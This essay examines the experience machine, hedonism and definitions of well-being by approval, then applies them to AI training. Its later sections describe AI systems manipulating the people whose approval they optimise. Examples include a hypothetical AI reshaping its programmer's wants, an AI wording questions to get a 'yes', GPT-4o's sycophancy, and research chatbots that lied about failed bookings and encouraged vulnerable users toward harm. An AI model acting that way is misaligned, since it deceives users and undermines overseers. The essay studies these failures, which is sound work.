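The figures vary too much for any single number to represent what people think of the machine. Summaries can also mislead. Buscicchi reports that 13% of De Brigard's students chose reality, but The Chronicle of Higher Education makes clear that this figure covers only the students who were told that their real life was in prison.

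Answers also vary between classes. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, published an essay quoting a teacher who said all but one student wanted to enter the machine for life. Familiarity with virtual worlds may be changing people's answers, but nobody has asked comparable groups the same question over time.

### How far bias explains the refusals

De Brigard attributes these choices to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. People who think they live in reality want to stay there, and many who imagine they live in a machine want to stay in the machine. When he told another group that their real lives were nothing like what they had experienced so far, 59% preferred the machine. He still holds this view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), where he adds risk aversion as a possible cause and points to people who find meaning in virtual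 environments such as Second Life.

His evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. With 24 students per group, the results for the unknown life and the life in Monaco differ by one student. As Rowland points out, reversing the scenario also makes status quo bias favour the machine rather than removing it. Yet about half the students who knew nothing about their real lives would still have given up the only life they remembered to return to reality, which, if anything, suggests that reality matters to them.

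The Boris scenario is a better test because neither option is the status quo. The share choosing the machine was about 40 percentage points higher in this scenario than in Nozick's original. In his later slides, Weijers attributes 16 of those points to removing distracting details, 12 to asking about a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality. Only the last change isolates status quo bias, but choosing for somebody else may also reduce it. Status quo bias therefore seems to account for between 12 and 24 of the 40 points.

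Disbelief explains some of the other refusals. Weijers judged that 34% of those who refused Nozick's machine had rejected the terms of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down, although Nozick stipulates that it works. Weijers judged that another 10% had overactive imaginations, because they found the machine scary or unnatural. Buscicchi thinks this second category is unfair, since the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

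Of the 79 students, 66 refused and 13 accepted. If we discard both groups anyway, about 37 refusals are left, which is still about three-quarters of the remaining students. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help much with such errors. In a 2018 study, Guido Löhr found them in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople.

Some people refuse the machine for the sake of others. One of Weijers's students wrote of having "responsibilities to others", and a philosopher in Löhr's study couldn't ignore a husband and son. Nozick tells readers to set such duties aside, though readers may not do so. These answers show that people care about more than their own pleasure, but a hedonist about well-being can agree that parents should look after their children and still hold that only pleasure is good for the person choosing.

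Basil Smith (2011) argued that De Brigard's students had a sensible reason to stay in the machine, since leaving meant losing everyone they knew. In his own survey of a wider range of people in two countries, 71% preferred to stay when returning to reality meant starting again.

Weijers (2011), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, called status quo bias the best explanation of the refusals, but in *There's No Place Like Home* (2019) he asked whether holding on to one's relationships is a bias at all. His surveys suggest that relationships explain many of the refusals, which fell from 58% to 32% once family and friends were out of reach. He concludes that Nozick overrated reality and that people matter more.

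This doesn't help the hedonist much. The machine in the first survey already offered better-feeling versions of everyone's friends, so anyone who wanted only pleasure would have accepted it. People who refused it but would have accepted once their real friends had gone apparently wanted those friends more than the better feelings.

Hindriks and Douven surveyed people about an experience pill that changes how they feel but, unlike the machine, does not change what they perceive. Those who take it still live among real people and events, which may be why it was so much more popular than the machine. A pill that improved people's overall functioning was even more popular, at 89%.

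The pure pleasure implant is at the opposite end of the scale, and only one of these studies comes close to testing it. Kelly Inglis (2021) asked people at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is plugged into a machine that gives constant pleasure and no simulated world. Only 5.3% thought it was a good future to aim for. Buscicchi warns that putting everybody in the machine may prompt moral judgements instead of judgements about well-being, and that some respondents may have pictured the bliss as boring. Even so, the result suggests that people who would accept Nozick's machine won't necessarily accept wireheading.

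### Equal pleasure and unequal pleasure

Even if everyone in these surveys had answered without bias, choosing the machine wouldn't make someone a hedonist. They might hold what Rowland calls pleasure-weighted non-hedonism, the view that reality is good for people but a large enough gain in pleasure outweighs it. Someone with this view would put Boris in the machine. They would also stay in De Brigard's machine to avoid prison and be less sure about the Monaco case, which is roughly the pattern De Brigard found.

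In Rowland's own survey, 81 respondents chose between two equally pleasant lives that differed only in whether they were real or in the machine. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good, but 73 respondents chose the real one. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought it would be safer or more pleasant.

Rowland didn't let respondents answer that the lives were equally good, which Buscicchi considers a serious mistake. Rowland replies that respondents also had to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference.

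The other complaint, which Buscicchi (2021) calls the freebie problem in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, is harder to answer. Someone who is 99% sure that hedonism is true should still choose the real life, because they would give up no pleasure and the real life has a 1% chance of being better. So the choice alone reveals very little about what people value. But most of Rowland's respondents explained that reality matters in itself, and someone who was just hedging would have no reason to write that. Most people seem to think contact with reality makes a life better, and to disagree widely about how much pleasure it is worth.

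### Explaining the intuition away

Hedonists can accept that most people would refuse the machine and say that those people are wrong. Matthew Silverstein (2000) argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire not to plug in. On this account, people want real friends and real achievements because these have brought them pleasure, and they keep wanting them even when the machine would bring more. If so, the refusals show how pleasure forms desires, not that anything besides pleasure is good.

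As Buscicchi notes, this relies on psychological hedonism, the theory that only pleasure ultimately motivates people. People who turn down the machine appear to be counterexamples, so a defender has to say that an unconscious desire for pleasure drives them. Buscicchi finds a weaker version plausible, in which some people may refuse because the thought of plugging in distresses them now, just as some avoid the dentist.

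*Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (Muehlhauser, 2011) offers more direct evidence against psychological hedonism. Muehlhauser first asks people whether they would accept maximal pleasure for an abnormally long life, on a machine that is then sent into deep space so that nobody can interfere. Most decline. Since people can misjudge their own desires, he then turns to the separate brain systems for liking and wanting. In one experiment, researchers gave rats intense doses of salt when the animals were short of it for the first time. The rats had never enjoyed so strong a taste of salt, but their brains showed the activity associated with wanting it, so past pleasure can't have taught them that desire.

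This is a good answer to Silverstein, but it doesn't refute hedonism as a theory of what is good for people. Robert Heath's patient B-19 wanted to keep pressing his button, and few would infer from this that pressing it was good for him. A hedonist can likewise accept that people really want real friends, but say that satisfying this desire is good for them only if it feels good.

Roger Crisp, himself a hedonist, considers a harder case for hedonism, in which two lives feel exactly the same. In one, a person really writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and finds love, while in the other a machine simulates all of this. Most people think the real life is better. Crisp suggests that humans came to admire achievement because early societies gained from praising productive members, and that people still admire it even when it no longer benefits anyone. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and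 Peter Singer (2014) add that the real novelist contributes something to the world, so people may be mistaking a morally better life for one that is better for the person living it.

That last point has some force for novels and discoveries, but less for love. Whether a man's wife loves him or only pretends to may make no difference to anyone outside the marriage, yet people still think he is better off if she really loves him. One can also tell a history like Crisp's about pleasure. Animals that enjoyed food and sex left more descendants, so humans would be drawn to pleasure whether or not it was good. If a useful origin discredits the belief that achievement is good, it should also discredit the belief that pleasure is good, unless hedonists have some reason to trust only the belief about pleasure.

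### Is pleasantness the same thing as goodness?

Sharon Hewitt Rawlette offers such a reason. She holds that pleasantness and intrinsic goodness are the same property, where intrinsic goodness is the value a thing has purely because of what it is like in itself. On her view, a scientist who listed every quality found in human experience would find, besides colours, sounds and smells, one quality that could only be called "good" and another that could only be called "bad". If she is right, people know that pleasure is good by feeling its goodness, and they have no comparable way of knowing whether achievement is good.

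G. E. Moore argued against defining "good" in terms of pleasure because it always seems sensible to ask whether something pleasant is good, but not whether something pleasant is pleasant. Rawlette replies that "good" has several senses. In her view, a torturer's pleasure is bad overall because of the cruelty that comes with it, but purely as a feeling it is as good as anyone else's. She thinks it would be incoherent to call pleasant feelings intrinsically bad in every way.

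Rawlette supports her account with the work of Paul Brand, a doctor who made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for leprosy patients who could no longer feel pain in their hands and feet. The sensors' warning signals didn't stop patients from injuring themselves. Brand's team then tried a system that caused pain in a part of the body that still had feeling, and patients switched it off. Rawlette concludes that the badness of pain is a felt quality that motivates people by itself, and that a neutral signal can't replace it.

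Even if Rawlette is right about all this, it follows only that pleasure is good and pain is bad, which Nozick and Yudkowsky could accept. Hedonism also requires that nothing else is good, and nobody can establish that by examining how pleasure feels. Rawlette can make it true by defining "intrinsically good" as "pleasant". But then Nozick can reword his claim to say that contact with reality is worth choosing for its own sake, and her definition gives no reason to deny that.

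The philosopher Lukas Gloor makes a related objection. He separates the uncontroversial claim that pleasure is always unobjectionable and often desirable from the controversial claim that people should always want as much of it as possible. He argues that introspection supports the first claim and that hedonists move from it to the second without justification. Gloor would prefer a short, easy life to working hard for a hedonistic paradise that lasted millions of years, although he does work hard for other people and for his relationships.

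He also describes two people who promised each other unending love before they were forced apart. After ten years of searching, each believes the other is dead. They are now queuing a few kilometres apart for separate experience machines, where each will meet a perfect imitation of the other. If only feelings matter, someone who knows this has no reason to tell them, because the imitations will make them at least as happy as a reunion would.

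Gloor argues that such cases show that hedonism conflicts with many people's most basic aims. He allows that hedonism can be a reasonable personal choice, and objects only to treating it as the truth about everyone's good. A hedonist can answer that people's aims don't determine what is good for them, so Gloor hasn't shown that the couple would be worse off in their machines. But the hedonist then has to claim that the search the couple care about most was valuable only for the feelings it might have led to, and needs a better argument for this than introspection about pleasure.

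Rawlette also has a practical explanation for why people refuse. Someone in a machine can't learn about or act on threats to their future happiness, so they have to trust the machine and whoever controls it. These are sensible reasons for a hedonist to stay out. If the machine were perfectly safe and nobody outside needed help, she thinks plugging in would start to look a lot less crazy. But Rowland told his respondents that the machine wouldn't malfunction and that both lives would be equally long and happy, and nine out of ten still chose reality.

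### Accepting the machine

Some hedonists accept the conclusion. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post would take the machine if it offered a convincing simulated world with the user "in the king seat". Another would probably accept too, but dislikes the thought of being cut off from everyone else and would be bothered if other people didn't get the same offer. Nozick suggests that such readers should notice whether their first impulse was to refuse. If they changed their minds only because they reasoned that nothing but experience could matter, they have applied hedonism to the case rather than tested it.

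That warning doesn't apply to people who never felt any reluctance, and their position is consistent. Both commenters seem to have in mind a rich simulated life, but hedonism would also commit them to preferring an implant that produced nothing but bliss, if it felt better than the simulation.

They would also have to say that the implant is better for everyone else, including the 58% of Weijers's respondents who turned down even the simulation. One attraction of defining value by human responses is that it lets people judge their own lives. A hedonist gives this up by recommending the implant to people who understand exactly what it would feel like and still don't want it.

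## Why a definition by approval rewards changing the person who approves

Defining a good life as one the person living it approves of seems to restore people's say in what counts as good for them. Most people disapprove of wireheading, so this definition seems to exclude it without any extra condition about friends, work or contact with the world.

But a person can approve of a future when they hear it described, or once they are living in it, and the two judgements can differ. These are the totals for the four 40-year futures:

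| Future | Approval beforehand | Approval from within |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 280 | 280 |
| A drug | 80 | 98 |
| A permanent pleasure implant | 40 | 400 |
| A dull life, with standards altered to welcome it | 40 | 400 |

Approval beforehand ranks the ordinary life far ahead. Approval from within ranks both altered minds 120 points above it, so the dull life ties for first. Hedonism gave the dull life 200 points and the ordinary life 240, because altering someone's standards doesn't make their days any more pleasant. Defining value by approval from within instead of pleasure therefore favors a change that a hedonist has no reason to want.

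Even so, there are good reasons to prefer approval from within. People who have emigrated, had children or lost their sight know things about those lives that they couldn't have known before, and it would be odd to tell a contented emigrant that their homesick younger self was the better judge. Life-satisfaction surveys also measure approval from within. But in ordinary cases people often judge differently later because they have learned something, whereas the person in the dull life has learned nothing and judges differently because somebody has changed their standard.

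### An AI told to do what its programmer wants

Yudkowsky describes what happens when a powerful agent uses approval from within as its goal. In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he imagines a programmer who tries to build an AI on the principle "Do what I want". X and Y are two things that the programmer might want, and the AI assigns these utilities:

| | The world contains 20 of X | The world contains 30 of Y |
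|---|---|---|
| The programmer weakly wants X | +20 | 0 |
| The programmer strongly wants Y | 0 | +60 |

Each number equals the quantity of the wanted thing multiplied by the strength of the desire, with a weak desire counting as 1 and a strong one as 2. Every cell looks reasonable by itself, because the AI gets nothing for supplying things the programmer doesn't want and gets more for satisfying a strong desire than a weak one.

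The AI can move between the rows by changing what the programmer wants. Suppose the programmer weakly wants X, and X is hard to obtain. The AI could work hard to produce X and get a utility of 20, or it could make the programmer strongly want Y, produce plenty of Y, and get 60. Yudkowsky suggests that Y might be iron atoms, which are very stable. The AI would then fill the world with iron, which the programmer would now strongly want.

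He considers three patches and rejects them all. First, the designer could cap the utility or make the AI ignore how strongly the programmer wants things, but the AI would still have a motive to make the programmer want something it could supply with near certainty. Second, the designer could forbid the AI to modify the programmer, but then the AI couldn't talk to the programmer, because talking to someone modifies them. Third, the designer could forbid particular methods of modification, but a superintelligent AI would look for methods that weren't on the list.

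Yudkowsky thinks these patches fail because people don't judge futures in this way. If they did, they would be delighted to be changed to strongly want something easy to provide. In the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, one reader objected that people sometimes do welcome such changes, since some study ascetic philosophies to want less, and many might accept a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another wrote that they wouldn't mind being blissed out by iron atoms.

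The ascetic and the juice drinker aren't really counterexamples, though. The ascetic already wants peace of mind and the juice drinker already wants to be healthy, so each can judge the change by their current values. They would probably refuse a pill whose only benefit was making them easy to satisfy. The reader who would accept the iron atoms may be a real exception, unless they would do it for the bliss.

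### Two calculators

Yudkowsky explains the difference with two calculators. When someone presses "2", "+" and "3", an ordinary calculator computes the sum of 2 and 3, while the other computes what it will itself display. An ordinary calculator can give wrong answers if it breaks, but the second can't, because whatever it displays, whether 5 or 17, is correct.

A definition by approval from within treats people like the calculator that reports its own output. Under this definition, whatever they end up approving of is good for them because they approve of it, so no procedure could damage their judgement about their own lives. Yudkowsky thinks people are like the ordinary calculator. They ask how to keep their friends from getting hurt, how everyone can have more fun, how to get more control over their own lives, and perhaps a thousand other things. None of these questions is about the asker's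 approval. Someone whose altered standards lead them to praise 40 dull years has started asking different questions, so their praise doesn't answer the original ones.

The essay was a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had summarized Yudkowsky's view as "'I should X' means that I would attempt to X were I fully informed". Yudkowsky rejected the summary because it still defines "should" by what the speaker would do. In his view, people who wonder what they should do are thinking about their friends and their freedom, not predicting what they would do.

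People can't write out the full list of questions that their values consist of, because the list is very long and they can't directly observe how their own brains work. Telling a machine to give whatever answers the person would give avoids the need for a list, but it makes the person's answers the standard of correctness, so the machine can satisfy the instruction by changing what the person would answer. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would examine the person, discover the questions and then answer them, and he admitted that he was still working out how to build one.

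### Human values and "human values"

The AI researcher Abram Demski describes the same gap as one between maximizing human values and maximizing "human values". The quotation marks distinguish a thing from its name, as when we say that snow is cold and "snow" has four letters. An AI that maximizes human values tries to bring about things like friendship and freedom, while one that maximizes "human values" tries to get a high score from whatever currently goes by that name, which it can do by changing what goes by that name.

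Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, divides wireheading into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem concerns a machine's own scoring system, and the solution, as in Tomasik's comparison, is to have the machine rate every plan by its current standards. A cleaning robot whose scoring box counts clean rooms will then reject a plan to rewrite the box, because rewriting it doesn't clean any rooms. Demski calls such machines observation-utility agents.

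The hard problem arises when the standard is in a person's head instead of in a box. The designer has to define how much the person likes a plan, and Demski thinks an AI can usually manipulate whatever the definition refers to, often to the point of wireheading. Solving the easy problem doesn't help, because a robot whose protected goal is to please its owner still has a reason to make the owner easier to please.

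Uncertainty about human values makes the problem worse. *The Pointers Problem*, another of Demski's essays, argues that even if an AI has a workable way to learn human values and can express them in its own concepts, telling it to maximize them can create perverse incentives while it is still unsure what they are. Armstrong (2015) explains in *Motivated Value Selection* that an AI that could ask its programmer "Should I do action A?" will already have some idea of the answer. If it expects a "no" and its current values favor a "yes", it may avoid asking, or word the question to get a "yes". Designers can't prevent this by starting with an AI that has no values, because it would have no motive to do anything, including learn. Everitt and Hutter have proved a more encouraging result for certain agents that treat reward as evidence, but it depends on strong assumptions.

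### Putting the person inside the plan

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a design that Demski regards as an attempt to turn the hard problem into the easy one. Christiano imagines an AI called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls this approval-directed behaviour. Arthur looks for the next action that Hugh would approve of, rather than the course of events that would leave Hugh most approving at the end.

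Some invented ratings show the difference:

| | Hugh as he is | Hugh after brainwashing |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur leaves Hugh alone | 7 | 2 |
| Arthur brainwashes Hugh | 1 | 10 |

An AI that maximizes the approval it will eventually receive brainwashes Hugh, because a brainwashed Hugh would rate that 10, while an untouched Hugh would rate being left alone 7. An approval-directed AI that consults Hugh as he is now leaves him alone, because he rates that 7 and brainwashing 1. Byrnes (2026) compares this case to the cleaning robot in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. The robot is safe because its present scoring box gives a low score to the plan to rewrite the box, just as Hugh is safe because he presently rejects the plan to brainwash him.

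The design depends on which Hugh supplies the ratings. Suppose Arthur learns from ratings that Hugh enters afterwards, and thinks there is a probability p that someone will have brainwashed Hugh by then. The expected rating is 7 − 5p for leaving him alone and 1 + 9p for brainwashing him, so brainwashing has the higher expected rating once p exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. Arthur might then brainwash Hugh because he expects Hugh to be brainwashed, making his own prediction come true. Christiano accepts that something like this could happen. Among other protections, he suggests defining approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action didn't take place. Approval alone doesn't protect Hugh, but this definition removes the incentive by specifying whose approval counts and under what conditions.

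There are also practical obstacles. Byrnes points out that one person considers several plans a second in daily life, and that useful AI systems might need billions or trillions of evaluations. No human could supply that many, so Arthur would need a learned imitation of Hugh, which might be wrong. Demski describes an ambiguity like the one in Cohen's example of the box and the camera. An AI trained on labelled cases of bridge-building might learn what a bridge is, or it might learn that "building a bridge" means whatever people labelled that way during training. The second rule agrees with every label by definition. Demski suggests asking people about imaginary worlds in which nobody is labelling bridges, but the AI would then have to explain its hypotheses in terms people understand.

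A second obstacle is Hugh's ignorance. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing futuristic nanotechnology and must decide whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". Hugh has no idea what that means, so neither he nor an accurate imitation of him could rate the idea sensibly. An AI that plans ahead without consulting Hugh doesn't have this limitation, so Demski doubts that approval-directed systems could easily compete with it.

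Byrnes has never believed in the training methods Christiano proposed for building such agents, but he thinks people sometimes work in a similar way. He gives the example of Alex, who admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval, and he may be sure he could get it by fooling Hugh into thinking he is honest. But the plan repels him, because when he considers it he imagines Hugh being appalled. That imagined disapproval matters more to him in the moment than the real approval he would get later. Alex might still go ahead if he had strong enough reasons, so pride influences his choice but doesn't guarantee it.

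If Byrnes is right, some minds already want approval without wanting to manufacture it. He doesn't know whether this leads to a safe design for AI. One reader of his post worried that nothing seems to correct the imagined Hugh if his opinions drift away from what is good.

### Judging every future by present values

People can use the same remedy without any AI by judging every possible future by the values they have now. In Yudkowsky's table, this means staying in the row where the programmer weakly wants X. Producing 20 of X is then worth 20, and producing 30 of Y is worth nothing, whatever the programmer comes to want later. A reader proposed this in the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, using the language of calculus to say that the AI should respond to changes in the quantity of X while holding the programmer's desires constant. This works better than forbidding the AI to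 modify the programmer. The two can talk freely, because the AI gains nothing by changing the programmer's mind. If the programmer now values having a mind that nobody has tampered with, tampering also counts as a loss.

Philosophers face a similar choice about what "good" means. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first published in 1989), David Lewis proposes that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*, he thought that to value something is to desire to desire it. The ideal conditions are "full imaginative acquaintance", which roughly means that the person fully imagines what the thing is like.

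This account already excludes some kinds of wireheading. The woman with the thalamic electrode clearly desired the stimulation, but when she begged for limits on her access to it, she seems to have wished that she didn't desire it. If so, she didn't value it in Lewis's sense. The dull life is harder to exclude, because a procedure that changes what someone admires could also change which desires they want to have. Whether Lewis's account excludes it depends on whether "disposed" refers to people's actual dispositions or to the dispositions they would have in the case under discussion. Lewis denied that his theory quite implies that different things would have been values if people had been differently disposed, but he added that "it comes too close for comfort".

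Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, considers both options for moral wrongness, which he takes to depend on disapproval. If wrongness varies with people's dispositions, and a change in the atmosphere leads everyone in some world to approve of torture for fun, then torture for fun is permissible in that world. Vallentyne finds this result crazy. We would want to call those people depraved and ignore their reactions. The dull life example raises the same problem on a smaller scale, with a surgeon causing the change instead of the atmosphere.

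Fixing the dispositions to the ones people actually have avoids this result. Vallentyne compares "wrong" to "water". People might identify water as the clear liquid that they drink and that flows in rivers, but the word refers to what that liquid actually is, H₂O. If some other clear liquid filled the rivers and people drank it, it still wouldn't be water. Similarly, if people's actual dispositions fix what "wrong" refers to, torture for fun stays wrong even in a world where everyone enjoys watching it.

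Vallentyne argues that this solution turns the account into a form of objectivism. If people's actual disapproval only picks out some feature of actions, such as failing to maximize happiness, then that feature is what makes actions wrong, and it would do so even if nobody disapproved. The same would be true of a good life. Present approval might pick out friendship, knowledge and useful work, and these would remain good for someone who no longer cared about any of them. Most people want this answer about the dull life, but it abandons the idea that people's responses make things good. In the earlier comparison with humour, a joke would stay funny even after everyone had permanently stopped laughing at it.

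Fixing the dispositions doesn't necessarily settle disagreements between people before and after a change, either. In one version that Vallentyne discusses, the dispositions that count are those of the speaker's society at the time of speaking. If a procedure altered an entire society, people could truly say beforehand that the dull life was bad, and truly say afterwards that it was good. Some philosophers find this acceptable for certain subjects. *What Kind of Relativism is Right for You?* (Egan 2021) describes several views on which people are mostly right about a subject even though their opinions about it differ widely from person to person or over time. But someone deciding today whether to have the procedure only needs a reason to use their present standards, not a refutation of their future self, and being the one who decides may be reason enough.

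### The costs of holding values still

Judging by present values may preserve present mistakes. *Moral Value, Response-Dependence, and Rigid Designation* (2020) gives the example of slavery, which was immoral when many people thought it permissible and would still be immoral if everyone came to accept it. A fixed standard explains why future acceptance couldn't make slavery right. But if slave owners had set that standard by their own values, it might have ruled out every later argument against slavery.

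How bad this is depends on what one holds fixed. Holding the slave owners' opinions fixed would have been a disaster, but holding fixed how they were disposed to respond after fully imagining a slave's life might not have been, if most of them would have been horrified. On Lewis's account, their opinion was a mistake if they were disposed to condemn it under those conditions. The account gives much weaker grounds for calling a slave owner mistaken if he could fully imagine a slave's life and still not care.

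People also seem able to doubt their own dispositions. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, mentions someone who cares about keeping their surroundings extremely clean and neat but doubts that this has much value. Lewis would ask for a detailed story in which something we are disposed to value turns out not to be a value, and he thought nobody could give one. Svavarsdóttir isn't persuaded that his theory captures the ordinary concept of value, though she thinks it might be defensible as a proposal to reform that concept.

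Judging changes by a person's present values can also rule out changes they would later be glad of. A 15-year-old might give 9 out of 10 to a life of touring with a band and 2 to a quiet life with children. At 40, the same person might reverse those ratings, and few people would want the earlier ones to bind them. This remedy still allows changes that people already want, such as acquiring new tastes, losing old cravings or becoming more patient. But it blocks changes whose point they can't yet see, which may include some of the most important in their lives.

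Yudkowsky's fixed questions allow more growth than a list of current preferences would. He accepts that moral arguments can change people's deepest values, and even what they count as a moral argument, as long as the changes all grow from the same starting point. Ord asked in the comments whether people whose preferences change meant something different by "should" before the change, or were wrong at one of the two times. One possible answer is that they were wrong if argument or experience changed their preferences, but now mean something different if a surgeon did.

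Svavarsdóttir offers a reason to treat these changes differently. She suggests that a defender of Lewis's theory should say that people ask whether something is valuable mainly to go through the thinking and feeling involved, rather than to get the answer. An oracle who just announced the answer would be as unwelcome as someone who named the killer to a reader on the first page of a thriller. A procedure that installs new standards skips this thinking and feeling.

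It is still hard to say which changes grow out of a person's original values. Suppose someone lowers their standards slightly each year and approves of each change. After 40 years they are content with the dull life, which would have appalled them at the start. Every step passes if we judge it by the person's values at the time. We could instead judge the whole sequence by their original values, and it would fail, but 40 years of moral progress might fail that test too.

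Judging by "present values" also favors whatever values a person currently has. These count against the dull life before the procedure, but against undoing it afterwards, because the person now gives that life 10 out of 10. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked what an AI should do if somebody had already reprogrammed everyone to like murder, both as murderers and as victims. It could restore their old preferences, stop the murders by force, or create more people for them to murder. An AI that constantly updated to current preferences would presumably help with the murders, while one that used preferences recorded when it was first switched on would do so only if the reprogramming came first. Whoever chooses the date needs a reason to trust the values people had then. Being earlier isn't enough, because earlier values can be worse, as they are for someone who has since recovered from an addiction.

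Finally, other people can win someone's approval beforehand without altering that person's brain. In the four-futures example, the person gives the implant 1 out of 10 on the basis of a description. A salesman might instead truthfully describe it as 40 healthy years without a moment of boredom, loneliness or regret. If the person then gave it an 8, the implant's total would rise from 40 to 320, above the ordinary life's 280. Armstrong's AI, which words its questions to get particular answers, could do the same with much more skill. AI systems trained on people's ratings have already learned a cruder method, flattery. Even an imaginary panel of ideal judges may not be safe, since Demski has described how an AI might corrupt one.

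Ruling out lies wouldn't exclude the salesman, who told none, and ruling out persuasion would also exclude teachers, friends and good novels. Surely the implant went against the customer's values all along, and the salesman only obtained approval that didn't reflect them. But this means that a person can approve of something sincerely and in advance and still be mistaken about what they value.

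## What happens when AI systems are trained on people's approval

Companies train AI systems on people's approval, so researchers can check part of the wireheading objection against evidence. A chatbot begins as a model that has learned to predict text. People compare or rate its responses, and a second model, called a preference model, learns to predict their ratings. The chatbot is then trained further with these predictions as the reward, so it more often gives responses that people would rate highly. Companies now add other rewards, such as checks on whether an answer is correct, but ratings still matter a great deal.

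It also matters when people give the ratings. A paid rater who compares two responses on a screen judges them from outside, much as Christiano's Hugh does when Arthur consults him before acting. But the conversation has already influenced a user who presses the thumbs-up button at the end of a long chat. If the chatbot has talked the user into something, the rating comes from someone who now agrees with it, which is a small-scale case of approval from within.

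### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began withdrawing it on Monday.

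OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some invented numbers show how that could happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose a frank response scores 8 on the main reward and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If user ratings have a weight of 20%, the frank response wins by 7.4 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering one wins by 7.2 to 6.8.

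Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. The small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. However, none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, and some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision.

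The effect of training on approval is hard to isolate in this episode because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether later ratings are any safer is a separate question.

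*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots already in public use, found that users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night. A model that learns to predict thumbs-up ratings can therefore favour such pleasantries even if nobody was rating them. The developers also found that users often skipped the button after a useful clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. They used these predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate responses, not directly as a reward in reinforcement learning.

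### Learning which users to mislead

Researchers had already shown in simulations that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could produce worse behavior than flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, the chatbot's ticket-booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to make the trip. In another, it learned to encourage users who were tempted by drugs, theft or violence.

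In the second setting, the problem persisted even when most simulated users preferred good advice. When only 2% would reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot still learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and encourage them, while behaving well with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the change.

The setting closest to wireheading involved users who hadn't decided whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience at first and gave higher ratings in the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made more users go ahead. It raised its ratings by changing the people who gave them, like Yudkowsky's AI that makes its programmer want iron. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting was unrealistic, and their results show that such training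 can produce this kind of behavior, but not how often it does so in commercial chatbots.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, later trained 11 models of different sizes in three settings adapted from the earlier study. They found that whether larger models were more exploitative depended on the setting. Half the simulated users in each setting were vulnerable, meaning they would reward harmful responses, and the researchers measured how much worse the models treated them than the other half. When the model played a life coach for users with problems such as drug use, larger models exploited vulnerable users less, with a correlation between size and exploitation of −0.84 on a scale from −1 to 1. Larger models exploited them more when giving general advice (0.81) or discussing politics (0.72).

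Part of the difference came from how the researchers set up the conversations. In the coaching setting, the model received a description of the user's weaknesses, but in the other two it had to infer them from the user's writing. After training, one model told a 23-year-old who was considering smoking to stay thin that "you'd be a fool not to try". In the coaching setting, harmless responses could also earn high ratings, and larger models tended to find them.

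Training on approval therefore doesn't always lead to manipulation, even when some users would reward it. It depends partly on whether an honest response can earn the same rating and on what the model already tends to do. Eshuijs and colleagues used a training method that can only strengthen responses the model produces fairly often. The method in the 2024 study selected the highest- and lowest-rated conversations from a large pool, so a rare harmful response could have more influence. The 11 models were all small by commercial standards, and a larger one might behave differently in any of these settings.

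### Flattery and apologies

Simulated users can't show how flattery affects people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common flattery is. Across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

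They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined a dispute in which the forum had judged them in the wrong, and read a response that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real dispute from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table compares the average answers of participants who got the flattering version with those of the others.

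| Experiment | Participants | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the response |
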